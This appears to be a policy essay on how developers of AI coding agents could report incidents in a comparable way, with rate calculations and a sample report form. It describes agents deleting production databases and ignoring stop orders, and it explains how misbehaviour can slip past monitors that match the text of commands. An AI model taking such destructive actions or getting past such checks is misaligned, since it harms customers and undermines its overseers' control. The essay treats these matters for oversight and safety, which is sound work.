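| Scheme | Who reports | What a report can spare them | Would it cover the deleted database? | Would it cover the blocked attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports to NASA | Individuals | A fine or suspension | No, accidents go to investigators | Yes |
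| EPA's policies | Firms | Some or all of a fine | No, if the harm was serious | Yes, if it broke a rule |
| Breach notification laws | Firms | Penalties for concealment | Usually not in the US, since nobody obtained the data | No |
| California's disengagement reports | Firms with test permits | Loss of the permit | Yes, if someone had to stop the agent | Depends on how the startup reads the definition |
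| Federal crash order | Manufacturers and operators | Penalties for concealment | Yes | No |
| Hospital disclosure programmes | Hospitals | Some lawsuits | Yes | Usually not, since nobody was hurt |

No scheme forgives serious harm in exchange for a report. Aviation regulators and the EPA waive penalties only for lesser events, and rules that require reports of serious harm rely on penalties for hiding it. Hospitals that disclose harm to patients still pay compensation. A single scheme that promised developers the same leniency for reporting an agent's deletions as for reporting its blocked attempts would have no successful model to copy.

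The voluntary schemes also needed a credible threat that unreported problems would be discovered. Pilots knew that a controller might have seen their mistake, and factories knew they could be inspected. Gailmard and colleagues found that voluntary systems can suffer from under-reporting even when they protect reporters. The customer's own logs may be the startup's closest equivalent to a controller or inspector, because they could reveal what its agent did.

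Proposals to copy aviation usually emphasise its confidentiality and immunity. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote Shrishak's 2023 proposal for a near-miss reporting system that would be voluntary, confidential and easy to use, with limited immunity from fines and a receipt for each report. A startup could accept all of these terms, but the aviation scheme is difficult to copy because it was designed for pilots rather than companies.

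A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing their licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away because it controls the licence. The pilot does not own the airline and loses no passengers by describing a wrong turn. A startup that reports on its own product mainly fears losing customers, and neither NASA nor any regulator can promise that those customers will stay.

Aviation treats companies differently from pilots. An airline or repair firm that wants leniency for its own violation must use a separate programme and report the violation directly to the FAA. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA can refuse leniency, and can shut a company down if it doubts that the company is fit to operate. This programme is a closer model for a startup than the better-known one run by NASA.

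Reports about products are also harder to anonymise. Aviation groups would not support the NASA scheme until airline names and aircraft makes and models were removed from its data. Pilots could still learn from a report about a confusing instruction at an unnamed airport. If an exchange for agents removed the name of the underlying model, other startups would lose the fact they most need. But if it kept the name and described the failure in detail, competitors might recognise the product, especially in a market with only a few sellers.

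At a startup, the engineer who saw the agent fail is the closest equivalent to a pilot in an aviation reporting scheme. An exchange could accept reports directly from engineers and remove both their names and the company's. But engineers have no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend, and no union to assure them that the recipient can be trusted.

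## What a comparable report would contain

Even if every startup reported its agent's failures honestly, a buyer could not tell from the reports which agent was safest. One startup may count blocked attempts, while another counts only actual losses. Startups may also differ in how much of their logs they read, from all of them to hardly any. A failure count also means little without the number of runs it came from. Researchers have proposed detailed forms for describing what an agent did and why, but these forms mostly omit the number of runs.

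### Why 12 failures can be better than three

A comparable report would give the number of runs and the share reviewed, along with the number of incidents. Suppose Company A's coding agent completed 400,000 runs last year, and the company reviewed all of them and reported 12 destructive actions. Company B's agent completed 20,000 runs, and the company reviewed a random tenth and reported three. A buyer who saw only the incident counts would probably choose Company B, even though its rate of destructive actions in reviewed runs was 50 times as high.

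| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions reported | 12 | 3 |
| Total runs | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Runs reviewed | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| Estimated rate per 100,000 runs | 3 | 150 |
| 95% range for that rate | 1.6 to 5.2 | About 30 to 440 |
| Estimated destructive actions in all runs | 12 | 30 |

Company B's estimate is rough because it comes from three events, and a fourth in the sample would have raised it to 200. Still, the two ranges are far apart, so Company B's agent almost certainly does worse per run, provided that both companies recognise failures equally well. The full calculation is:

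rate = failures found / (runs × share reviewed × share of failures that reviewers recognise)

A company can estimate the last term by planting recordings of known failures among its logs. If Company A's reviewers catch 40 of the 50 it plants, its estimated rate rises from 3 to 3.75. The reviewers would have to miss 98% of destructive actions for Company A's agent to be as bad as Company B's appears to be.

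The calculation for Company B works only if the company chose the 2,000 runs at random. If it reviewed them because they contained delete commands, it may have found every destructive action, in which case its rate would be 15 per 100,000.

The companies must also mean the same thing by a run. Suppose Company A's agent makes five tool calls in a typical run and Company B's makes 250. If both take 0.6 destructive actions per 100,000 tool calls, Company B's agent takes about 50 times as many per run. A report that gives both rates would serve a buyer, who needs the rate per run to judge the risk of handing over one task, and an engineer, who needs the rate per tool call to judge which agent is less likely to act destructively at each step.

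Large laboratories have begun to publish some of these numbers. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic first missed an incident in a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. A much larger search covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A startup could not search on that scale, but it could state in one line which logs it searched, how many there were and how it chose them.

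### What public records leave out

Collections of public reports cannot supply the missing denominators. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidate reports of agent-related events and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. They warn that the registry cannot show how often agents fail. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself, 24% involved actual harm. That share depends heavily on who publishes, rising to 31% without the reports from one prolific website and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

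The same problem affects lists of one company's failures. In the post about the deleted PocketOS database, Crane listed earlier cases in which Cursor users had lost files or seen the agent ignore an order to stop, and concluded that they formed a clear pattern. The list is a good reason to limit what the agent can access, but without the number of runs it cannot show that Cursor is less safe than its competitors.

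Kumar and colleagues had to write rules for what counts as one event. Several articles about the same deletion make one record, as does a campaign with many victims. A weakness and a later attack that exploits it count separately only if the attack has its own source and there is a separate question of whether it caused actual harm. Matching cases by date would count the PocketOS deletion twice, because the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026, while the OECD entry is dated 27 April. The OECD entry also lists real estate among the affected industries, although PocketOS mainly serves car rental companies.

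Errors of this kind are common. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to check 253 incident records against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Sources contradicted another two, including a story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.

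Some facts are missing from nearly every public account. Kumar and colleagues left the agent's level of access and the victim's financial loss out of their analysis because too few sources gave them. The developer needs to record such facts at the time, because nobody can add them reliably years later. Incident databases also record different fields and share no system of categories, a problem that *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) set out to fix.

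### Recording more than one cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent failures into three groups:

- **System factors** belong to the agent itself: its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access or misleading information.
- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

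The database deletion had a cause in each group. The startup's scaffolding let the agent delete data without approval, the customer had left a full-access key in the project's files, and the agent misread a configuration file and treated the production database as a test copy. The startup could add an approval step, the customer could replace the key, and the model provider might be able to train a more careful model. If the form had room for only one cause, the startup would be tempted to choose the customer's key.

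The startup should also state its evidence for each cause, since an agent's later account of its mistake is weak evidence. Ezell and colleagues caution that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts does not always match the process that produced the action.

Outsiders can test some claims about causes without the company's logs. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline, each in two versions that differed only in whether the blamed cause was present. For the Replit deletion, they built one project whose tests used the production database and another whose tests used a temporary one. Current models destroyed production data in about half of the sessions with the first project and in none of the 15 sessions with the second. This supports the reported cause but does not prove what happened at Replit, because the researchers had to use neutral defaults for details missing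 from the reports, such as the model name or system prompt.

Naming the exact hazard also makes a report more useful to other developers. After each tool output, Wang and colleagues added a warning that described the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the production database. The rate of harm fell for all five models tested, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Other developers could not write such a warning from a report in which a startup disclosed only that its agent "behaved unexpectedly".

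### Four proposals for what to report

Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer should put in a report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact model and system versions, settings that affect the output, and a description of each tool. The developer would keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the agent, and records of each tool's state before, during and after the failure.

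Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list 17 elements for reports on attacked agents. Several come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened. The startup might have designed its agent to ask before deleting anything, while the customer had turned that check off. A report that described only the design would leave out the most important fact. The list also covers who delegated the task and whose identity the agent used, which matters when one agent gives work to another.

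But a form designed around attacks will not suit most failures. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues reconstructed, 62 involved no attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that their description of the agent could also work for accidents, but the startup would still need somewhere to record ordinary mistakes and the harm they caused.

The OECD's broader proposal covers every kind of AI system. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 criteria from four existing schemes to 29. Many of the 29 have fixed answers, which makes reports easier to compare. The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so one form can cover both near misses and incidents.

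Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the submitter's details, supporting material, the AI system's role, the severity and the type of harm. A startup could complete all seven without naming the model. The closest field to a count of total runs is the breadth of deployment, which has options from a pilot project to widespread use, so two startups could choose the same option even if one had a hundred times as many runs.

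The form for reporting flaws comes closest to measuring frequency. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends that reports about a system's outputs include how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts. This is a rate under test conditions, so to work out the rate in use, a reader also needs to know how often those conditions occur in use. If an agent deletes the database in 15% of tests with a particular file layout, and one customer run in 10,000 has that layout, the expected rate in use is 1.5 per 100,000 runs.

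| Field | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues | OECD framework | Flaw report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Agent incidents | Attacks on agents | Incidents and hazards from any AI | Reproducible flaws |
| Model or system version | Yes, exact | Versions of tools and data | Optional | Identifies the system |
| Record of actions | Redacted logs, with full logs kept | Messages, reasoning, tool calls, data read and written | Description and supporting material | Description and timestamps |
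| Access and autonomy | Tools and access requirements | Both as designed and as used | Highest level of autonomy, optional | Not a main field |
| Cause | System, contextual and cognitive | Evidence for tracing the cause | Role of the AI system | Steps that reproduce the flaw |
| Harm | No set categories | No set categories | Severity and type required, amount optional | Policies that the flaw violates |
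| Frequency | No | No | Breadth of deployment only | Rate in tests, recommended |
| Share of runs monitored | No | No | No | No |
| How the developer checked the fix | No | No | Actions taken, but no check | Not a main field |

None of the four includes the number of runs in ordinary use. They were designed mainly to explain individual events, and the startup can explain a deletion without knowing how many runs went right. Buyers and insurers need the extra numbers because they have to compare agents.

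No standard has settled what a comparable report should contain. McGregor credits the OECD framework with starting work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO, two standards bodies, but Matias and Zhang wrote in October 2026 that no standards for AI incidents existed yet. They want separate standards for reporting an incident and for analysing it afterwards, and rules on declaring conflicts of interest. Such rules matter for a small developer because the engineer who analyses the failure may have written the code that caused it.

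### A report on the deleted database

A short report for the running example could combine the most useful fields from the four proposals with the missing numbers. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who can complete it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Incident: the agent deleted one customer's production database | Startup alone | Little, if the customer is unnamed |
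| When | Deleted on 3 March at 14:02; the customer noticed at 14:11 | Startup alone | The customer's identity, if its outage was public |
| Task | Repair a failing test | Startup alone | Customer data, if the startup quotes the full request |
| Actions | Found a key, treated the database as a test copy, sent one delete command | Startup alone, if it kept logs | Customer data in the raw log |
| Access | Key with full rights; no approval step | Startup and customer | A weakness in the customer's security |
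| Model | Name, exact version and settings | Startup, with the model provider confirming the version | Trade secrets, if the startup keeps its choice of model private |
| Agent | Version 2.3; system prompt changed nine days earlier | Startup alone | Trade secrets, if the startup attaches the prompt or code |
| Suspected causes | System: no approval step. Contextual: key in project files. Cognitive: misread a configuration file | Startup, with the model provider for causes in training | Trade secrets about the agent or model |
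| Harm | 3,000 people's records unavailable for six hours, then restored | Customer | Customer data and business losses |
| Frequency | One deletion and four blocked attempts in 600,000 runs over a year | Startup alone | Trade secrets, because the number of runs reveals sales |
| Monitoring | Software searched every run for delete commands and caught 45 of 50 planted examples | Startup alone | Gaps that an attacker could use |
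| Fix and check | Deletions now need approval. In a rebuilt copy, the old version deleted the database in 15 of 30 runs and the new version in none | Startup alone | Little |

The startup can complete eight of the 12 fields alone. It needs information from the customer for two and from the model provider for the other two. If the provider does not reply, the startup can write "unknown" for the causes in training and still send the report.

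Most of the sensitive material is in the raw logs, not in the answers. The startup can report that the agent found a key and that the database held addresses, without including the key or any of the addresses. Pustozerova and colleagues would go further and replace free text with categories broad enough for each to contain several reports. That protects customers better, but the detail another developer most needs, such as the layout of the configuration file, may not fit into any category. A confidential exchange could receive the detailed report and publish only the broad categories.

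The number of runs is harder to disguise. If the startup gave only a range, such as 100,000 to one million, its deletion rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 per 100,000 runs. It could instead publish the rate and show the total only to an exchange or auditor, who would check the calculation.

Someone might also cause an incident on purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a system with a reporting duty so that its owner has to reveal confidential information. This is a good reason to limit what a report contains, but not to keep fewer logs, because the startup would need them to investigate the attack.

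### Checking the fix

A failure may continue after monitoring stops detecting it, because training an AI system against a monitor can favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) therefore wants developers to report independent checks of their fixes.

An ordinary software fix can have a simpler version of the same problem. Suppose the startup's approval step and its monitor both look for the word "delete". If the agent instead overwrites every record with blanks, it needs no approval and sets off no alarm, and the startup's next report would show zero deletions. Wang and colleagues found that defences that match the text of an action were weaker than others because some rephrased attacks still got through. A better check would compare the database before and after each test run, whatever commands the agent used.

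The startup must also run enough tests. According to Wang and colleagues, 15 runs without harm are still compatible with a failure rate of about 20%, and 30 runs with a rate of about 11%. To show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs, the startup would need about 3,000 runs without harm. It can avoid most of these runs by recreating the conditions in which the agent failed and testing the old version too. In the report above, the old version deleted the database in half of its runs, so if the fix had changed nothing, the chance of 30 runs in a row without harm would be about one in a billion.

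A startup can rebuild an incident without spending much on computing. Wang and colleagues' AI agents built 108 replications at an average of $3.28 each, though a startup's engineer would also need time to check that the copy was realistic. The result would apply only to the conditions tested, so an agent that behaved safely with one file layout might still behave unsafely with another.

Public accounts seldom describe how a developer tested its fix. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) announced a 48-hour delay on volume deletions in a changelog on 1 May. Abdelwahab had already written that the problem "can't happen moving forward". Neither account describes how Railway tested the change. A customer could test this fix by deleting a spare volume and restoring it. Changes to an agent's system prompt are harder for customers to check, so the developer's own test results matter more for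 those changes.

### Making reports cheaper

A small team can spread the work by sending a short notice first and the full report later. The notice needs to cover only what happened, when, which model and agent version were involved, what access the agent had, and who may be affected. The team can send the notice before finding the cause, which makes it easier to meet the short deadlines in data protection law and the SAFE draft. It should mark the notice as provisional, because first accounts can be wrong, as Crane's was about the backups.

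Software can collect much of the full report automatically. The scaffolding already handles every tool call, so it can record the time, model version, command, permissions and result. Longpre and Appel's form likewise fills in some fields automatically on submission. Storage costs little for an agent that works with text. At 50,000 runs a month and 20,000 tokens a run, the startup would produce roughly 4 gigabytes of logs a month, or 24 gigabytes over six months.

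Customers' privacy is a better reason to delete old logs than the cost of storage. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, with a longer period from the start for agents that do risky work and an extension if a failure needs investigation. The startup could keep the records of a run for a year if it used a powerful key, and delete most of the others after a month or two.

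Writing one report for everyone would also help. After the deletion, the startup may have to inform its customer, its model provider and an exchange, and each may want a different form. Longpre and Appel propose a coordination centre that would pass a standard flaw report to everyone who needs it, including other developers, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. The same arrangement could work for incidents if each recipient received only the relevant parts. The customer needs to know which key the agent used, while the provider needs the model's inputs and outputs. But a centre that held many unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for hackers, and somebody would have to pay for its security.

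Small developers can pool their figures to estimate failure rates that none of them could measure alone. A startup with no deletions in 50,000 runs can say only that its rate is probably below 6 per 100,000. If 30 startups of that size pooled a month of runs and found six deletions in 1.5 million, they could estimate an average of 0.4 per 100,000 without revealing whose agents had failed. The average would not help a buyer choose between them, but each startup could compare its own record with it, and an insurer could use it as a starting point for setting premiums.

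Pooled figures are anonymous only if the pool is large enough. With two members, each can subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a competitor could learn other members' figures in a larger pool by submitting carefully designed reports. The exchange would therefore have to verify its members and withhold totals based on only a few of them.

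### Whether long forms deter reporters

The main objection to this much detail is that a founder who sees a long form may decide not to report. Pustozerova and colleagues worry that an administrative burden could cause further failures, and they leave open which fields should be mandatory. Perset and colleagues made most of their fields optional, partly to streamline reporting. These are experts' judgements, and nobody seems to have measured whether a longer form reduces the number of reports from AI developers of any size.

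The objection is plausible, particularly for near misses, where even a small burden can deter a report. The late disclosures under the EPA's Audit Policy suggest that time matters too, but the obstacle there was the deadline rather than the length of the form.

Very short reports also create problems for the people who use them. If a startup saves an hour by leaving out the model version, every other developer using that model may have to guess whether the warning applies to them.

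A sensible compromise would be to require very few fields and choose ones that allow comparison as well as description. The title and supporting material that the OECD requires do little to help anyone compare two agents. The model version, the agent's access, the number of runs and the share of runs reviewed would help much more, and software can fill in most of them. A startup that has never counted its runs could answer "unknown", so a buyer would at least know not to read much into its low number of failures.
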